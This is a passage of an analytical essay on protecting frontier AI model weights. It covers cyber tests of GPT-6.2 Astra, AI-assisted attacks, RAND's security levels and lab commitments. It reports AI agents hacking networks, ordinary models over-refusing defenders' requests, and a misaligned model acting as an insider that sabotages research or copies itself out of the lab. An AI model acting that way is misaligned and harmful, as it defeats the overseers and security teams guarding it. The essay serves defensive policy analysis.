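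Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect what the public versions will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

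The lack of a security team is the test's most important limitation for judging hidden intrusions, because the test doesn't penalize noisy activity and so can't show whether a model could have avoided detection. The disabled safeguards matter less for the attackers who most worry a laboratory, since a state with its own models can train them without safeguards.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is convincing evidence for this particular network. If the true success rate were 78%, twelve straight successes would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. But all twelve runs attacked the same simulated company network, not a training cluster. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, describes the target as an enterprise network. The results don't establish whether the same model can take over hardened networks in general.

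The pace at which AI's cyber capability is improving is easier to establish. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI tracks the length of tasks models can do, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth per year. Newer models then exceeded that projection too.

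AI models have also broken into real systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most such break-ins in the summer of 2026 used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials.

### Attacks in the real world

Criminals used AI less inventively in 2026 than the test results might suggest. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using automated tools that security testers had built for legitimate work. They combined these with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

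This change was recent. Martin reported in September that software companies were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. As late as 3 November, Martin wrote that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found. The November finding doesn't quite contradict this, because attackers can use AI in many more of their attacks without exploiting many more flaws, particularly if they rely on old weaknesses and stolen passwords.

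On 1 December, the day AISI published its results, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a more urgent tone than it had a week earlier. Its paper *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. The two assessments can both be right, because the earlier one described attacks the agency had seen, most of which presumably used weaker models than the ones that solved Zero Energy. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) falls between them and predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want.

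The number of known flaws also overstates the danger. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has hardly changed. Most flaws are in obscure products, or are too hard to exploit or too minor to be worth an attacker's time.

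A steady share of a larger total is still an increase, though:

100,000 flaws × 1.4% = 1,400 exploited flaws

If the same share applied to 2025, when the total was less than half as large, attackers exploited fewer than 700 flaws that year, and the number would have at least doubled since. The count includes only exploitation that someone noticed, so it may never include a state agency's use of a zero-day against one carefully chosen target.

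### Defenders have the same tools

With AI, defenders find and fix many flaws before attackers discover them. The Linux kernel's thousand patches in a month are a burden for the operators who have to install them, but each one removes a way in. Over several years, this could leave attackers with fewer flaws to find, especially old ones like Copy Fail. In the meantime, attackers can also use each published patch to learn where to look on servers that haven't installed it.

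OpenAI has tried to give defenders better access to its models than attackers have. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the company released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders in August because ordinary models had refused many defenders' requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that thousands of people at about 2,000 approved organisations were using OpenAI's programme to review code, investigate suspicious activity, search for flaws and write patches. Those organisations are a small fraction of all that run servers, and the number of users doesn't measure how many attacks they prevented.

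Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks attackers will benefit more from AI for now. In Martin's account, Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defences struggle to keep up.

In a training cluster, for example, a mistake by an attacker's agent wastes an attempt, while a defender's agent that wrongly cuts off a host can stop a training run. The operator will therefore want a person to approve the defending agent's decisions, which slows the response. Similarly, AI can write a patch in minutes, but somebody still has to test it with the accelerator driver and restart the hosts.

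AI laboratories are better placed than most defenders because they can use their own strongest models before anyone else has them, and without refusals. A run costs a few hundred dollars, so a laboratory could have a model attack a copy of its cluster after every major change. The tests would be more informative if the laboratory's security team tried to detect each attack as it happened, since AISI's results don't establish whether defenders would catch the model.

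### When open-weight models catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer can't watch how people use it or close their accounts, and its safeguards are easy to remove. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones therefore indicates how long defenders have before a new ability becomes available to nearly everyone.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI tested models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on individual tasks and simulated networks, and found them much cheaper to run than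 the closed models they matched.

Criminals didn't benefit from this at once. In early 2026, Check Point found that forum users managed far less with models on their own hardware than they had hoped. One established seller of hacking tools called self-hosting "more of a burden than something productive". Others estimated that a useful set-up would cost between $5,000 and $50,000 and need months of training. In one comparison that Check Point cites, commercial models reliably wrote exploit code that would at least compile, for about three cents per flaw, while the code from self-hosted models was often broken. By November, the NCSC named cheap and capable open models as a reason for the rise in attacks, so the situation seems to have changed within the year.

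If Epoch's estimate holds, an open-weight model could match Zero Energy's conquerors fairly soon:

mid-November 2026 + 6 to 7 months = mid-May to mid-June 2027

This is only a rough guide. The AI Security Institute cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in ability that began with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A developer might also decide not to release the weights of a model that capable. Attackers with stolen or resold access to closed models don't have to wait for an open one if they can get past the safeguards without the developer noticing.

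## Does AI-assisted malware change the security level a laboratory needs?

The security level a laboratory needs depends on who is likely to attack it, and AI-assisted malware doesn't change that by itself. But it does mean that a given level takes more work to reach. If criminals can use AI to build tools that only state agencies used to have, defences that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer be enough. More capable models can also raise the level a laboratory needs, because they are worth more to the strongest attackers.

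### How RAND scored the attacks

For each of the 38 attack routes on its list, RAND looked for evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. When it found none, it still included the route if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public.

Experts then scored how feasible each route was for each of the five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. The score takes into account whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would consider the attack worth the cost and risk.

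The scores are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND combined these responses into what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" and overruled opinions that contradicted known cases. This is a sensible way to collect expert judgement, but a one-point difference may mean very little.

A one-point difference in score can still change the security level a defence is assigned to. For each attack route, RAND found the weakest class of attacker that scored above 1 and put the defence against that route in the matching level. For example, if OC1 to OC3 score 1 and OC4 scores 3, the defence belongs in SL4. RAND then revised the lists with the experts, because defences affect one another and a good system needs some redundancy.

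RAND warned that the scores described feasibility at the time and that some might change substantially. It expected new kinds of attack to appear and new knowledge and infrastructure to make existing attacks accessible to more people. AI coding assistants are a good example of the second change.

### What each level asks for

The table shows the measures most directly relevant to container escapes and hidden code. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND groups its measures by subject, not by attack technique, so the division into rows is approximate.

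| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container escape | Dedicated machines for weights; as little code as possible with access to them; very frequent software updates | Isolated weight storage; a strict list of permitted programs; confidential computing | A completely isolated network; software only from the laboratory itself or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Persistence in the kernel | Frequent comparison with a gold image; frequent searches for intruders | Continuous checks for compromise on every device with access; hardware protection for monitoring logs | An active search for zero-days in crucial systems |
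| Persistence in firmware | Security checks when choosing hardware | Source-code audits of all hardware used on devices | Formal verification of key hardware; routine device inspections; hardware only from the laboratory itself or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Independent layers of security | Two | Four | Eight |

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved because several of its measures still had to be developed. It thought that laboratories would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it.

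The last row is the simplest summary of how the levels differ. At SL3, an intruder who defeats one layer should still face another. RAND doubles the number of layers at SL4 because state attackers may have many zero-days and other abilities years ahead of public knowledge.

A laboratory's security level depends on whether its system would probably stop the attackers in question. Implementing every measure on RAND's list doesn't prove that it would, because RAND describes the measures as estimated minimum requirements that will need correction over time, not as a compliance standard.

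### Why SL3 becomes harder to reach

RAND defines SL3 as security that can likely stop OC3 attackers, such as criminal syndicates and insiders. The definition doesn't mention any particular technique, so new malware can't change what SL3 means. It can change which defences SL3 requires. Suppose that AI makes one attack slightly more feasible for OC3 groups:

Before: OC3 scores 1 and OC4 scores 3, so the defence belongs in SL4

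After: OC3 scores 2 and OC4 scores 3, so the defence belongs in SL3

A laboratory that built everything on the old SL3 list would now be missing something, even though nothing in its own systems had changed.

Zero-days are the clearest example. RAND lists four ways of running unauthorised code, of which the easiest is exploiting flaws that already have a patch and the hardest is having a ready supply of zero-days. It already tells laboratories at SL3 to assume an attacker may have some zero-days. But an AI tool found Copy Fail in about an hour once a researcher had the right idea, and a criminal group with similar tools might collect many such flaws. RAND gives large numbers of zero-days as its reason for asking for four layers at SL4. If criminals also have large numbers of them, two layers are probably not enough for SL3.

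One could also say that such a group has moved up to OC4. RAND's classes combine resources with capabilities, but with AI a group might have ten members, a budget of $1 million and some of the tools of a state agency. The laboratory would either count the group as OC3 and have to add defences to SL3, or count it as OC4 and need SL4, and it should end up building much the same thing in both cases.

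A laboratory could misleadingly claim to have reached SL3 by pairing the old attacker category with the old list of security measures. A useful claim would state the date of the assessment and the tools the laboratory assumed attackers had.

The budgets in the definitions have become a poor guide as well. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network for a median cost of $168. The rough ceiling for an amateur operation is $1,000:

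$1,000 ÷ $168 ≈ 6 attempts

An amateur can now afford to try this, but can't reproduce the result with money alone, because the test ran without safeguards or active defenders and gave the model a head start.

Cheap attempts also matter because RAND's scores describe a single operation. If each operation has the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − chance per operation)^number of operations

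AI could make a laboratory less safe just by making operations more common, even if each one is no more likely to succeed. If each operation has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, ten operations give about an 18% chance that at least one succeeds, and a hundred give about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a defence that stops one may stop others like it and each failure may alert the security team, so the increase may be smaller.

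### Why better models need more protection

The security level a laboratory needs can rise as its models become more valuable to steal, which has little to do with malware. A state agency has a much stronger reason to use its best people and tools to steal a model that could automate AI research than to steal one that is slightly better than a free model. Thiergart and colleagues' main case for SL5 is a laboratory close to automating AI research, because rival states would want to acquire such models or stop others from having them.

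Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also links security to what models can do. It recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could substitute for the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

These recommendations would make sense even if malware had not improved since 2024. But malware and the incentive to steal weights will probably grow together, because a model that is very good at hacking is useful to attackers and also more attractive to steal. A laboratory with such a model would need a higher security level just as that level became harder to reach.

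Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 for models that could automate AI research is hard to reconcile with its aim. It wants to prevent anyone, including teams backed by the most capable states, from becoming much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. But SL4 is meant for those states' standard operations, and such a model might well justify a top-priority operation, which would call for SL5, as the task force assumes. Anthropic does leave some room for a higher level by saying that the requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime.

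### What AI-written malware doesn't change

Malware is only one part of an operation. Of RAND's 38 routes, seven involve unauthorised physical access and five involve people on the inside:

(7 + 5) ÷ 38 ≈ 32%

AI might help an intelligence agency choose an employee to approach or write a convincing message, but it can't carry a drive out of a data centre, and placing a spy in a job still takes months. These limits are reasons to doubt that AI makes a small criminal group as capable as a state. They don't make the laboratory much safer, though, because a thief needs only one route that works.

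AI adds to the defences a laboratory needs, but it also makes some of them cheaper. RAND expects an SL4 security team to be able to find zero-days itself, which in 2024 meant hiring scarce specialists. A laboratory can now give much of that work to its own models. It can also use them to run the automated weight-theft attempts that RAND includes in SL4 testing.

Attackers still have a timing advantage, because defenders have to test new tools before relying on them. Nevo makes this point in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources in particular. Nevo also co-authored RAND's report.

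A physical limit on outgoing data works equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the malware. Hardware protections such as attestation and confidential computing are less certain because they depend on firmware, which AI can search for flaws. A laboratory that expects attackers' tools to keep improving should therefore prefer protections built into the physical design.

This suggests that AI-assisted malware matters most for SL3 and least for SL5, which already assumes an attacker with excellent custom tools and years to prepare. A laboratory aiming for SL3 can no longer assume that criminals lack such tools, so it would be wise to adopt some SL4 measures early. Continuous checks for compromise, a strict list of permitted programs and hardware protection for logs are good candidates because none requires a new kind of accelerator.

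### How far the experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed mainly over details at SL3. They disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation.

AI makes this disagreement more important. If the SL3 measures can already stop the most capable states, they should also stop criminals who acquire some of those states' tools. But if nothing can stop those states, the spread of their tools is alarming for everyone.

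Neither extreme looks convincing now. The network that GPT-6.2 Astra took over followed many standard security recommendations, which counts against the optimists, although nobody was defending it at the time. The pessimists seem to overlook strict limits on outgoing data, which would significantly hinder any thief working over a network. The pessimists have a better case if the state can get people into the building.

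Opinions also varied widely on whether attackers have direct access to zero-days at scale, which is probably the route that AI changes most. RAND found much more agreement about other digital attacks, so its scores are a better guide to password theft than to zero-day access, which is now the most important question for the kernel.

The experts also disagreed about how many staff should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the laboratory cuts that number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests giving staff more restricted ways to work with the weights, which would ease the conflict. This would also help against AI-assisted intruders, because there would be fewer broad-access accounts to steal.

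### The SL5 draft's attacker and timetable

In the SL5 draft of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues assume an OC5 attacker, the top of the scale, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The attacker has expertise years ahead of what is public and can use the access to other systems that a state has built up over decades.

The draft aims to protect a laboratory's model weights, its research, its software and the data going into and out of its models, and to prevent sabotage as well as copying. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the laboratory.

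Headcount may soon be a misleading measure of an attacker's capability. A hundred experts with thousands of AI agents might find flaws and write malware as fast as a much larger organisation, though they would still lack the informants, physical reach and existing access of a major intelligence agency. The draft's description of the attacker therefore still fits a state reasonably well, but it is no longer a good guide to how many groups can do the technical part of that attacker's work.

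The task force behind the draft wants laboratories by 2028 or 2029 to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. A laboratory wouldn't have to accept the full cost and inconvenience until it had a model that needed SL5. Six months is long enough to move staff and models into a secure facility but not to design one, so Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on what takes longest, such as buildings, new accelerators and the ability to vet staff.

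The plan has two weaknesses if a laboratory discovers only after training that a model needs SL5. A thief could copy the weights in far less than six months, and the laboratory would have to keep the model offline or use it very little until the stronger protection was ready. Nevo suggests small, secure pilot facilities that could take in such models in an emergency.

The other weakness is timing. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its models could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. That is about a year before the earliest date in the task force's plan.

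Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data. Their timetable is best understood as the date by which SL5 might be possible if laboratories, manufacturers and perhaps governments start now.

### What laboratories can't do alone

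Nevo argues that competition won't produce enough security, because a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. Nevo therefore proposes a national programme, including a government-owned data centre built to SL5 at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Under the proposal, American intelligence and military agencies would also test important AI systems every quarter, using real zero-days and physical break-ins.

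*AI Security Priorities*, which reflects the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, ranks a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first in importance, and better sharing of information about threats and incidents second. A laboratory can't achieve either by buying better equipment.

Deterrence would reduce an attacker's willingness to attempt a theft, which RAND includes in its scores. A government that fears sanctions or retaliation may not attempt an attack even when it has the tools. But deterrence depends on detecting a theft and identifying the thief, and a good rootkit makes both harder, so deterrence can't replace monitoring.

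*AI Security Priorities* ranks a public collection of security resources first for cost-effectiveness and specifications for top-tier red-teaming second. In red-teaming, a hired team attacks a system to test it. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells this service to laboratories and governments, and the paper discloses that the company could profit. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the red-teaming ranking, although RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Irregular would less obviously profit from deterrence and information sharing.

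### What laboratories have promised

Anthropic's current policy, which took effect in July 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. SL4 appears only in the recommendations for the industry. For its own models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections, which it calls ASL-3, and to complete ambitious security research projects.

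Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, despite their similar names. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers that ASL-3 has to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at the time was large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. RAND includes insider threats in SL3, so a system that meets ASL-3 could still fall short of SL3.

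Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because a careful developer that paused might let careless ones take the lead. This argument is reasonable for pausing development but less persuasive for protecting weights, because a thief who takes Anthropic's model gains whatever that model can do, however careless its competitors are. The argument still partly applies, since strong security could slow the company down.

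The exception is that if Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

Anthropic's roadmap has firmer dates. The company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of major security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres, because it was building more data centres and running more of its work directly on physical servers. The addition is sensible because firmware matters more to a company that runs its own hardware. But the July 2027 target is later than when Anthropic thinks automated research might begin.

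Anthropic has also tested isolated networks like those in the SL5 draft. In May 2026 it doubted that they were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slowed down work, and it planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes are useful progress, but without matching physical security they don't protect weights from a state.

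In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

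CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes this as a pause in releasing a model. Anthropic also paused general releases, but it made that decision separately, because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. According to CyberScoop, Amodei might extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

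In six weeks, a laboratory can install patches, rebuild hosts, replace credentials and reduce the number of people with access, but it can't obtain new accelerators or build a secure facility. The delay therefore can't take a laboratory from SL3 to SL5, though it sets a precedent for holding back a valuable training run until the weights are safer. Earlier in the year, in September, Fortune (2026) mentioned recent training pauses at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which some people in the industry credited to an open letter from AI employees.

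The comparison with other laboratories is less up to date, because it concerns the second versions of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks. In one essay, Nevo criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event, and OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures for models that make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Both companies may have strengthened their plans since.

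### What outsiders can check

Laboratories have good reasons to keep some details of their defences secret, but this makes most promises about weight security hard to verify. Anthropic's show the problem:

| Commitment | What an outsider can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the policy and all changes to it | Dated versions with the changes marked | Whether daily practice matches the text |
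| Publish a risk report every three to six months | Whether it appears and what it covers | Redacted details |
| Complete most planned security improvements by July 2027 | Anthropic's own account of its progress | Many details of the protections |
| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | The announcement | When the run actually starts |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the security of model weights. The company promises to disclose where it has redacted a public report, and outside reviewers can sometimes see more. If a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer access to almost everything, and the reviewer must publish an assessment.

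These reviewers may lack the expertise to judge a server's defences. Anthropic requires them to have expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, which is a different skill from finding a rootkit. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether its protections work.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company. CyberScoop names METR, SecureBio and Accenture and says they have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. They might confirm that a delay took place, but they would also need permission to examine the hosts before they could say anything about the weights.

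A laboratory could make a more useful promise, without helping attackers, by committing to hire a skilled outside team to try to steal a decoy model and to publish how much time and access the team had and whether it succeeded. RAND already asks for elite external red-teaming at SL3 and for repeated attempts to steal weights at SL4. The laboratory would have to repeat the test because the result would soon be out of date as attackers' tools improved.

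State laws require developers to publish some information about their security, but less than one might hope. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. They may redact details for security reasons. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate document.

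SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law's definition counts theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign agency could therefore steal a complete model, and the developer would not have to report it under that part of the definition. This is a serious gap, because a careful thief would have good reason to avoid visible harm.

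New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

A similar Illinois law starts on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Those audits will reveal more about weight security if the auditors test the defences than if they only check that a developer followed its published framework.
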